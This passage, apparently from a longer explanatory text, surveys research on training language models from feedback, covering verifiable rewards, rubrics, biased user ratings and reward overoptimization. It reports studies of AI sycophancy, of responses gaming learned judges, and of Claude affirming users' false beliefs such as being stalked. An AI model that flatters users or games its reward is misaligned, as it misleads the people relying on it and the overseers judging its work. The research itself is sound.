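But feedback can only reward responses that the model produces, and a negative rating may not help it produce a better one. Suppose the user gives 8,000 a thumbs-down, which the developer records as a reward of −1. In the example with separate scores, this lowers the score for 8,000 by 0.30, raises the score for 2,000 by 0.25 and raises the score for 6,000 by 0.05. The score for 2,000, which is also wrong, rises five times as much as the score for 6,000, the right answer, because the model already gave 2,000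 a higher probability.

The rater's judgement also limits what feedback can teach. Suppose a rater can rule out 2,000 but finds 8,000 as convincing as 6,000, and gives both a reward of 1. On average, the update raises the score of 8,000 by 0.175 and that of 6,000 by 0.0125. The wrong answer, 8,000, gets 14 times the increase because the model writes it 14 times as often. With a reward model, the rater's mistake can spread to similar questions that nobody rated.

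### Cases that mix the two

Many training signals combine evaluation and instruction. We can compare them by asking whether each one depends on the model's attempt and whether it gives the model a better answer.

| Signal | Depends on the attempt? | Gives the model a better answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer to imitate | No | Yes |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Yes | No |
| Verifiable reward | Yes | No, although the developer may have one |
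| User's correction | Yes | Yes, if the user is right |
| Score from a rubric | Yes | No |
| Rewrite by a stronger model | Yes | Yes, if the rewrite is better |

When developers train a model on math problems with verifiable rewards, they use reference answers as feedback. The developer may have a reference answer of 6,000, for example, but the model receives only a signal showing whether its own answer matched.

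Withholding the answer means the developer doesn't need a worked solution, and the model can use any method and wording that leads to 6,000.

A model can also reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning and still earn the reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that their models had solved. At least one response contained correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems solved by the original model and 23 of the 25 solved by the trained one. It is therefore unlikely that most of those successes were lucky guesses, but the result doesn't show how often faulty reasoning would have earned a reward.

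This kind of check also rewards presentation. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that an untrained model scored higher on all their tests when they accepted a correct answer in any of the boxes meant for the final result. They attribute part of the early improvement from verifiable rewards to models learning to present answers in the expected form.

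A developer can also get more information out of the same reference answers by giving partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool, with three versions of the reward. One rewarded only exact matches, and the other two gave partial credit for overlap with the reference. The exact-match reward did worst in each of three repetitions, even when the researchers scored the models by exact matches. The researchers suggest that partial credit creates more differences within a group of responses for the model to learn from, but they didn't establish that this was the cause.

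A user's correction is feedback that contains a possible reference answer. Instead of reducing the correction to a thumbs-down, hindsight learning trains the model to imitate the version of itself that has seen it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each token. What a model can learn therefore depends more on the information in the training signal than on whether its developer calls the method imitation or reinforcement learning.

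A rubric is a list of scoring criteria, often with weights, like those Lv and colleagues trained a model to write. For the tax question, a response might earn 3 points for subtracting the allowance, 1 for applying the right rate and 1 for the correct total. The answer of 8,000 would get 1 point, and a response that subtracts the allowance but gets the final multiplication wrong would get 4. Eight wrong responses could therefore receive different scores and produce an update, whereas all eight would score zero if they were only checked against the correct total of 6,000.

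Whoever writes a rubric has to know what a good response contains but doesn't have to write one. This makes rubrics attractive for reports and advice, where no exact answer exists. But a person or a model still has to apply the criteria, and an LLM judge might award the 3 points to a response that mentions the allowance without subtracting it. Training would then encourage such responses. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which replaces the exact check with a learned one, describes exact checks as reliable because the model being trained can't directly manipulate them. A learned judge provides less protection against such manipulation.

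When a stronger model rewrites a response, the rewrite serves as a reference answer tailored to that response. The developer can train the original model to imitate the rewrite, or record a comparison in which the rewrite is preferred to the original, as Jin and colleagues did with rewrites from a small Llama model. If the rewrite keeps the good parts of the original, training does not penalize them. The method requires a model that can identify what was wrong with the response, and any mistakes that model makes become part of the reference answer.

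### A binary reward, a reference solution and a critique

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three of these signals on the same mathematical problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, in three ways:

- With a binary reward, the model wrote eight responses to each problem, and GRPO rewarded those with the correct final answer.
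- With a reference solution, the model wrote one response. A fixed copy of the original model then calculated how likely each token would be, given a worked solution by a stronger model. Training moved the first model towards the copy's probabilities.
- With a critique, the procedure was the same, but the copy saw comments on that particular response instead of the worked solution. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the comments. It had instructions to repeat correct steps word for word, replace the first wrong step and continue from there.

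The last two methods closely resemble hindsight learning, but use a solution or a critique instead of the user's next message. The researchers chose 312 problems that the small model solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts. They trained on 282 and kept 30 for testing, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training signal | Average share of attempts correct | Most common answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
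|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Kara and Ersoy explain why the critique did better by looking at the signal for individual tokens in sample responses. In one, the model solved the problem correctly but used a different method from the reference solution. The reference solution still penalized this good answer, giving nearly every token a negative signal because the copy now preferred other words and steps. The critique gave positive signals throughout. In a response with one wrong step, the critique's negative signals clustered around the error, while those from the reference solution were spread over the whole text.

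The wording of the critique also mattered. When the critic called a step correct without repeating it, the copy drifted towards other phrasings, and correct tokens got negative signals. When the critic quoted a wrong step in full before correcting it, the copy tended to repeat the error, and even the wrong tokens got positive signals. These are examples rather than averages over many responses, but they suggest that a brief "that part is right" from a user could be harder to learn from than it looks.

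The experiment is best understood as comparing two ways of delivering the same reference solution, either as its author wrote it or fitted to the model's own attempt. The critic was given the reference solution, and when the model was wrong, the critique included a corrected solution with the final answer. The experiment therefore does not show that feedback beats reference answers.

The scores are also less precise than they look, because the test had only 30 problems and the difference between 86.67 and 90.00 per cent is one problem. The researchers used those same problems to pick the best point in training separately for each measure and method, which inflates all three methods' scores. They report that the binary reward ended about 8 points behind the other two methods on average accuracy, compared with a gap of 16 points between the best scores. They had also deliberately chosen hard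 problems, where all eight attempts in a group often fail and a binary reward helps least. The lead over the binary reward is large enough to take seriously on problems like these, but a bigger test is needed to confirm the critique's lead over the reference solution.

Critiques are also more expensive than reference solutions. A developer can reuse a reference solution in many training runs, but a critique applies to only one response, and a much larger model had to write each one.

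### Does a verifiable reward add abilities?

If a model can learn only from answers it already tries, reinforcement learning might just make its existing successes more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k for a problem the model solves with probability *p*. Training that makes new problems solvable should raise pass@*k* even when *k* is large, whereas training that only makes existing successes more frequent would raise pass@1 but have little effect at large *k*.

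Yue's team found that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their original versions when given few attempts per problem, but that the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The originals also gave reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that they could already produce it before training. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods make a model more likely to use abilities it already has, but somewhat narrow the range of problems it can solve.

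*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes that cost mainly to losses on problems that the original model solves only occasionally. With few attempts per problem, training can settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct one appears and is rewarded.

Chen and colleagues accept that breadth falls but dispute the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. With GRPO, pass@1 on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from 64.5 to 77.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 96.2 to 93.0. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell.

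The researchers blame the losses largely on continuing to train the model on problems it can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is almost 100 per cent, and further updates only narrow the range of solutions it writes. On two harder tests, the last 15 training passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. With GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these groups of attempts, but this version gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers.

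Failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time. If training raises that rate to one in 50, the problem counts as newly solvable, although the model could sometimes solve it before. Whether this is a new ability or better use of an old one depends partly on how "ability" is defined, and no practical number of attempts would settle the question.

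Breadth doesn't always shrink, either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of training. On school-level problems, its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its success within 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They still regard this as better use of existing knowledge, since the model could solve nearly all the problems at the start. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these became no more accurate as the model's training went on. This is evidence against one kind of internal change on fairly easy problems, but it doesn't show whether that change occurs on harder ones.

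Cai and colleagues combined reference answers with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems and had a stronger model write solutions. Ten were problems the model in training had first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten were just beyond what it could solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on the written solutions before using GRPO. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. The written solutions included self-checks and alternative approaches, so the models may have learned to work more thoroughly as well as learning particular methods. Either way, a small number of reference answers apparently gave the models something that reinforcement learning could build on but had not produced by itself.

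There is fairly strong evidence that the usual reinforcement learning recipes mostly help models succeed more often at problems they could already sometimes solve. The evidence that reinforcement learning can do nothing else is weaker. None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the limits of the much larger training runs at AI companies. The dispute also matters less to someone who asks a question only once. For the woman with the tax question, a model that gives the correct answer of 6,000 nine times out of ten is far more useful than one that gives it once in twenty, even if both could have found it in 256 attempts.

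## What users approve of, and who bothers to say so

A program that checks responses against a reference answer scores every response, but most users read a response and leave without rating it. Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1 per cent of messages from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, receive a "love" reaction. A developer who learns from ratings therefore depends on which users give them. Even if everyone rated every response, the ratings would still reflect what people like, and people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

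### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Suppose a developer tries a warm style of response on 10,000 users and a plain style on another 10,000. Among the users who press a feedback button, those who are delighted or content choose thumbs-up, and those who are annoyed choose thumbs-down.

| Users | Warm style | Plain style | Chance of pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
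| Content | 3,000 | 7,500 | 0.1% |
| Annoyed | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1% |

On average, the warm style gets 80 thumbs-ups from delighted users, 3 from content ones and 30 thumbs-downs, so 73 per cent of its ratings are positive. The plain style gets 20 thumbs-ups from delighted users, 7 or 8 from content ones and 15 thumbs-downs, so 65 per cent of its ratings are positive. The warm style gets better ratings even though it satisfies only 70 per cent of its users, compared with 85 per cent for the plain style.

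The ratings are misleading because delighted users press a button 20 times as often as content ones, and the plain style mostly leaves people content. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. More users would make the developer more certain of the percentages but would not correct them. With ten million users per style, they would still be 73 and 65.

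Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either. The two groups in an A/B test are alike before they see any responses, but the responses then affect who rates. Counting thumbs-downs per user instead of per rating would help here. The warm style has 30 and the plain one 15, which correctly shows that the warm style annoys more users, because annoyed users press the button equally often in both groups. Counting thumbs-ups per user would widen the warm style's misleading lead, to 83 against about 28.

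Users give Meta's love reactions unevenly. Han and colleagues found that the reactions cluster in emotional chats with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give one to end a conversation warmly. A correct tax calculation probably rarely gets one. When the team trained its classifier, it raised the share of examples with a love reaction to 10 per cent. This gave the classifier more positive cases to learn from, but added nothing from users who never react. Users also rarely give a love reaction to a refusal, even a justified one, so the classifier sometimes penalized valid refusals. The team tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this helped only marginally.

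### Weighting by the inverse of the rating rate

If the developer knew how likely each user was to rate, the repair would be simple. One delighted user in 50 presses a button, so each rating from a delighted user should count 50 times. A rating from a content user should count 1,000 times and one from an annoyed user 100 times. For the warm style this gives

80 × 50 = 4,000 delighted

3 × 1,000 = 3,000 content

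30 × 100 = 3,000 annoyed

so the estimate is 70 per cent satisfied, which is correct. The same weights give 85 per cent for the plain style.

In general, let *N* be the number of users, *y_i* be 1 if user *i* is satisfied and 0 if not, and *p_i* be the chance that she rates. The estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of y_i / p_i over the users who rated

User *i* enters the sum with probability *p_i* and, when included, adds *y_i*/*p_i*. Her average contribution is therefore *y_i*, the same as if everyone rated. This method, like the reweighting of chat logs, fails for any group that never appears in the data.

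In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied this method to recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or songs. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so low ratings are scarce. To test the method against known answers, the researchers used a computer to fill in a complete table of film ratings, then revealed 5 per cent of it, with high ratings more likely to be included.

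One experiment compared several ways of predicting users' film ratings. One predictor was correct except that it gave five stars to some films the users would have given one star. Another gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. Over all the ratings, visible and missing, their average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. A simple average over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look far better, because most of the one-star ratings that would have revealed its mistakes were missing. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the errors over all the ratings.

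The weights make the estimate less stable. In the chatbot example, seven or eight ratings represent 7,500 content users of the plain style. If only five of those users pressed the button, the estimate would fall from 85 to 60 per cent. Schnabel and colleagues also tested a version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users, which would give 80 per cent in this case. This version has a small bias, but its estimates often vary less.

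### Why the rating rate is hard to know

A company that decides by lottery which items get a rating knows the rates because it set them. When users decide for themselves, the company has to estimate the rates. One method that Schnabel and colleagues used relies on Bayes' rule:

P(rates | opinion) = P(opinion | rated) × P(rated) / P(opinion)

The developer can calculate both fractions in the numerator, which are 83/113 and 113/10,000 for satisfied users of the warm style. But the denominator is the share of all users who were satisfied, which the developer was trying to find out.

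The usual correction is to collect ratings for a small random sample. One of the real datasets in the study had over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users chose themselves. Some users had also rated ten songs chosen at random. The researchers used 5 per cent of these random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how likely users were to rate a song, and tested their predictions on the rest. Weighting the ratings using these estimates cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989.

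A small sample helps a lot there because the researchers could apply the same rates to every song. A chatbot developer can't assume that the rates are the same for every version. In the example, about 1.2 per cent of satisfied users rate the warm style but only 0.3 per cent rate the plain one, because fewer of them are delighted with it. If the developer measured how often satisfied and annoyed users rate the warm style and applied those rates to the plain one, the estimate for the plain style would move from 65 per cent to 61, further from the true 85. The developer would need a random sample for each version, and those samples would be enough to compare the two versions without the buttons. The buttons would still be useful for collecting many individual training examples.

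Schnabel and colleagues also tried predicting who rates what from known traits, which needs no random sample. They had 290 online workers shop for a coat, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. Weighting the ratings using traits such as the shopper's age and the type of coat reduced the mean squared error from 1.202 to 1.093. The method requires known traits to account for the link between liking something and rating it, and a chatbot log doesn't record how pleased the user was.

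According to *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023), unbiased ratings are costly, so companies have few of them. A chatbot company can ask randomly chosen users for a rating, but it can't make them answer, and those who ignore the question may again be the users who are merely content.

### Confident tone and length

Getting a rating from every user would not correct errors that most raters share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which errors affect people's ratings and which go unnoticed. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten types of error. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered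 the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material also lowered it, but by much less.

The team then gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected judgements of 1,500 texts. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers generally overlooked some factual errors, more when the text was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

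The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may simply sound more assured. The comparison with their own checks is better evidence that tone hides errors, although the people who checked the texts had also designed the experiment. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, and readers may have become more wary of fluent text since. Readers can still tell at once that "You owe 8,000" is more assertive than "I think it's 6,000, if the allowance applies to you", but they have to look up the rules to check the figure.

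The effect of length is harder to isolate because a longer response often contains more information. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed the preference to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style. These figures don't prove that anyone preferred a wrong answer, because the preferred answers could all have been among the 48 per cent without errors.

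Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagree about how much detail they want, so one group may strongly prefer longer answers while another has no preference or prefers shorter ones. Approval of formatting, like approval of length, is hard to interpret, because a list can make steps easier to follow or make a thin answer look organized. Chatbot Arena's operators publish rankings that correct for both length and formatting, which suggests that at least one of them affects votes.

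### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of sycophancy in an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice, using

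P(A beats B) = sigmoid(α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + … + α_23 φ_23)

Here φ is 1 if A has more of a feature than B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal, and α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of people's choices, though not always the strongest. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, for instance from 50 to 56 per cent. In a separate test, people usually, but not reliably, preferred a truthful response to a well-written one that confirmed a user's mistaken belief.

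These results don't distinguish between agreeing with users who are right and agreeing with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an LLM judge to assess whether the user's claim was valid and to score each response's agreement from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). They applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, to HH-RLHF (the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used) and to Community Alignment (judgements from annotators in five countries). The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

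| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is evidence against the common explanation that chatbots flatter because raters generally like flattery.

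The Chatbot Arena votes fit that conclusion less well. The 23.4-point gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims is the largest in the researchers' breakdown by type of claim, and agreeing with those claims was the wrong response. The researchers also didn't adjust the gaps for other differences between the two responses, so some of the more agreeable ones may have won because they were clearer or more complete. The judge seems fairly reliable, since it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

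Some of the variation may depend on who does the rating. In Chatbot Arena, where people bring their own questions, the gap rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when the claim was consequential. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose. The crowdworkers may have found it easier to welcome a correction because they were answering for an imaginary user.

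People show a clearer preference for agreement in experiments where they ask for advice about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also describes research in which participants judged sycophantic models to be less biased. Developers can't detect flattery from the ratings of users who mistake it for impartial advice.

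### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the largest study of what users approve of in practice. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. In severe cases, Claude agreed that government agents were stalking the user, called a partner "toxic", or wrote whole messages to a love interest, which the user apparently sent unchanged.

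Such conversations are rare. In a sample of 1.5 million from December 2025, 0.076 per cent showed severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three severe kinds. To find out how users rate them, the researchers studied 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8 per cent were thumbs-ups. A language model classified each interaction by its potential to disempower the user and by signs that this had happened.

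Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average for all three kinds. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values or adopted the model's moral judgements.

The contrast is partly built into the definitions. The classifier counted a case as a harmful action only if the user expressed regret and linked it to Claude's influence. Someone who has just told a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A person with a new false belief usually has nothing to regret yet. The result is good evidence that ratings can miss harm the user hasn't noticed. It is weaker evidence that users reliably report harm they have noticed, because many people who regret a message will never return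 to the conversation to say so.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues list several limits of their study. They couldn't tell how the same user would have rated a different response at the same point, or which part of a long conversation a rating was about. Users choose whether to rate, so the ratings may over-represent very good and very bad experiences. The classifier makes mistakes, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

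Self-selection could have produced part of the main result. The flagged conversations are often personal and emotional, and people may be more likely to leave a rating after feeling understood than after getting a working spreadsheet formula. As with the warm style, the share of thumbs-ups could then be higher even if the share of satisfied users was the same or lower. Timing may also have contributed. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common, so more of them come from months with higher approval. Timing alone could explain a difference of at most about 4 points, because no month's average was above 83.7 per cent. The researchers checked whether subject matter explained the pattern and found it consistent across topics.

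They also tested whether a reward model favours disempowering responses, as users' thumbs ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such responses and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then chose the answers scored highest by a standard Anthropic reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. This didn't change the rate of disempowering responses much in either direction, so the reward model apparently didn't favour them as users did, but didn't correct for that preference either.

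### Upvotes on forums

Developers also train models on votes that people cast for each other's writing. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 comparisons from 18 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote comments up or down. Each comparison pairs two comments on the same post, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred.

A comment's raw score depends on how many people see it as well as on how good it is. Suppose 2,000 people see an early comment and 3 per cent upvote it, while only 500 see a later one and 8 per cent upvote it. The early comment gets 60 upvotes and the later one 40, although a larger share of readers liked the later one. The Stanford dataset therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment is also the newer one, so that extra time can't explain its lead. This removes the most obvious distortion, but it also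 discards pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better.

It also can't remove the influence of earlier votes on later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured this on a news site where users vote on comments. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments an upvote or a downvote as soon as they appeared and left the rest alone. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to upvote a comment that had received the artificial upvote, and the comment's final score was 25 per cent higher on average. Readers tended to correct the artificial downvotes, and these had no lasting effect.

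Since the researchers assigned the votes at random, quality can't explain the difference. If two equally good comments would each have ended with 40 points, an early upvote could raise one of them to 50 on average, and the dataset might record a preference that nobody had. The size of the effect depended on the topic, so the error may be larger in some Reddit communities than in others. Chatbot ratings don't have this problem, because users can't see how others rated the same response.

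On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 1,023 scores 10, which limits the advantage of answers on popular pages. Acceptance counts as much as doubling the votes. It is probably better evidence than votes that an answer solved the asker's problem, since voters may not have tried the answer, but the asker may accept the first one that works and never see a better one.

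### When approval is good evidence

People's approval is still evidence that a response was useful, and it is often the best evidence a developer has. In the Hosking study, refusals hurt ratings most, which is reasonable when the request was harmless. Sharma and Tong's raters rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. A confident tone helps when the answer is right, because the reader knows what to do next. Agreeing with a correct statement is accurate, and a longer answer may save a follow-up question.

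Some responses that researchers classify as disempowering look like good service. One of the invented users in Anthropic's test of the reward model has work deadlines and laundry, hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, and asks the model to "just decide for me". Both sample responses tell the user to stop and eat, but one then gives a firm plan for the next hour and the other hands the decision back. The grader counted the firm plan as supporting disempowerment, and the reward model scored it higher (0.84 to −0.14). Many people would also prefer the firm plan. Giving a tired person a single piece of practical advice is very different from running someone's love life for months, but a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between them.

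Meta has some evidence that reactions reflect more than a passing mood. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of love reactions on a new user's first day went with 8 per cent higher odds that the person was still using Meta AI in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-downs went with 7 per cent lower odds. But Cheng's participants also wanted to return to the model that flattered them, so coming back doesn't prove that the advice was good. Sincere approval can also be a bad guide, as when users praised a model for breaking its safety rules.

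Approval is most trustworthy when users can judge the result for themselves and bear the consequences, as with a joke, a recipe they have cooked or code they have run. Ratings given before the consequences are known, as with tax advice or a message to an estranged brother, are the least trustworthy. Asking users again a week later would help in some of these cases, but even fewer would reply.

Even after correcting perfectly for who leaves ratings, the developer would have to decide how much strong feelings should count, as with preference comparisons. In the opening example, the plain style satisfied more people, but the warm style delighted four times as many. If a content user counts as 1, an annoyed one as −1 and a delighted one as 3, the warm style scores 12,000 and the plain one 9,000. If a delighted user counts as only 1.5, the plain style wins by 7,500 to 6,000. The two styles tie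 when delight is worth twice as much as contentment, and the developer can't tell from the ratings how much delight is worth.

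## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a large change in how often a chatbot flatters. Suppose that people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 55 per cent of the time. Sharma and Tong's team found effects of about this size in crowdworkers' choices. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the flattering response only 0.2 points higher. But training with the penalized objective described earlier would multiply the odds of a flattering response by e^(0.2/β), which is about 55 if β is 0.05. If 2 per cent of the chatbot's responses were flattering before training, about 53 per cent would be flattering afterwards.

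Random errors in the score matter too, because training looks for high scores and overrated responses have them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, where the score is true quality plus an independent error and both follow a normal distribution. If a response scores *s* points above average, its true quality is on average above the mean by

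s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and scoring error vary equally, a response that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better. Choosing only higher-scoring responses widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still rises. Quality usually falls only if the errors get worse as the model moves away from the kind of response that people compared. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra paragraphs stop helping.

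### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a developer can push a score before true quality falls, an effect they call overoptimization. Measuring this with people would have taken too many ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized a language model's responses against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the responses' true quality.

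They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The true score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

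α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With best-of-*n*, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks at a distance of 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls to zero at a distance of 5. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The small reward model's score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

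The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training and peaked at almost the same distance.

The researchers also tested the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At any given distance from that model, models trained with and without the penalty had the same true quality, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

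The experiment covers only the small reward models' errors in predicting the large one's preferences, which counted as correct by definition. With real raters, a score can also be wrong because the raters are mistaken about what is good for them, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### How the curve has held up

DPO has no separate reward model, but pushing its training too far can also make responses worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in *d* did about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows Gao's exact formula. Correcting the training objective for response length did not fix the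 problem and may have made it worse.

Gao's team could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

The developer should therefore increase the allowed divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. Allowing less wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and allowing more risks overoptimization. The formula also implies that the achievable gain grows slowly with data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

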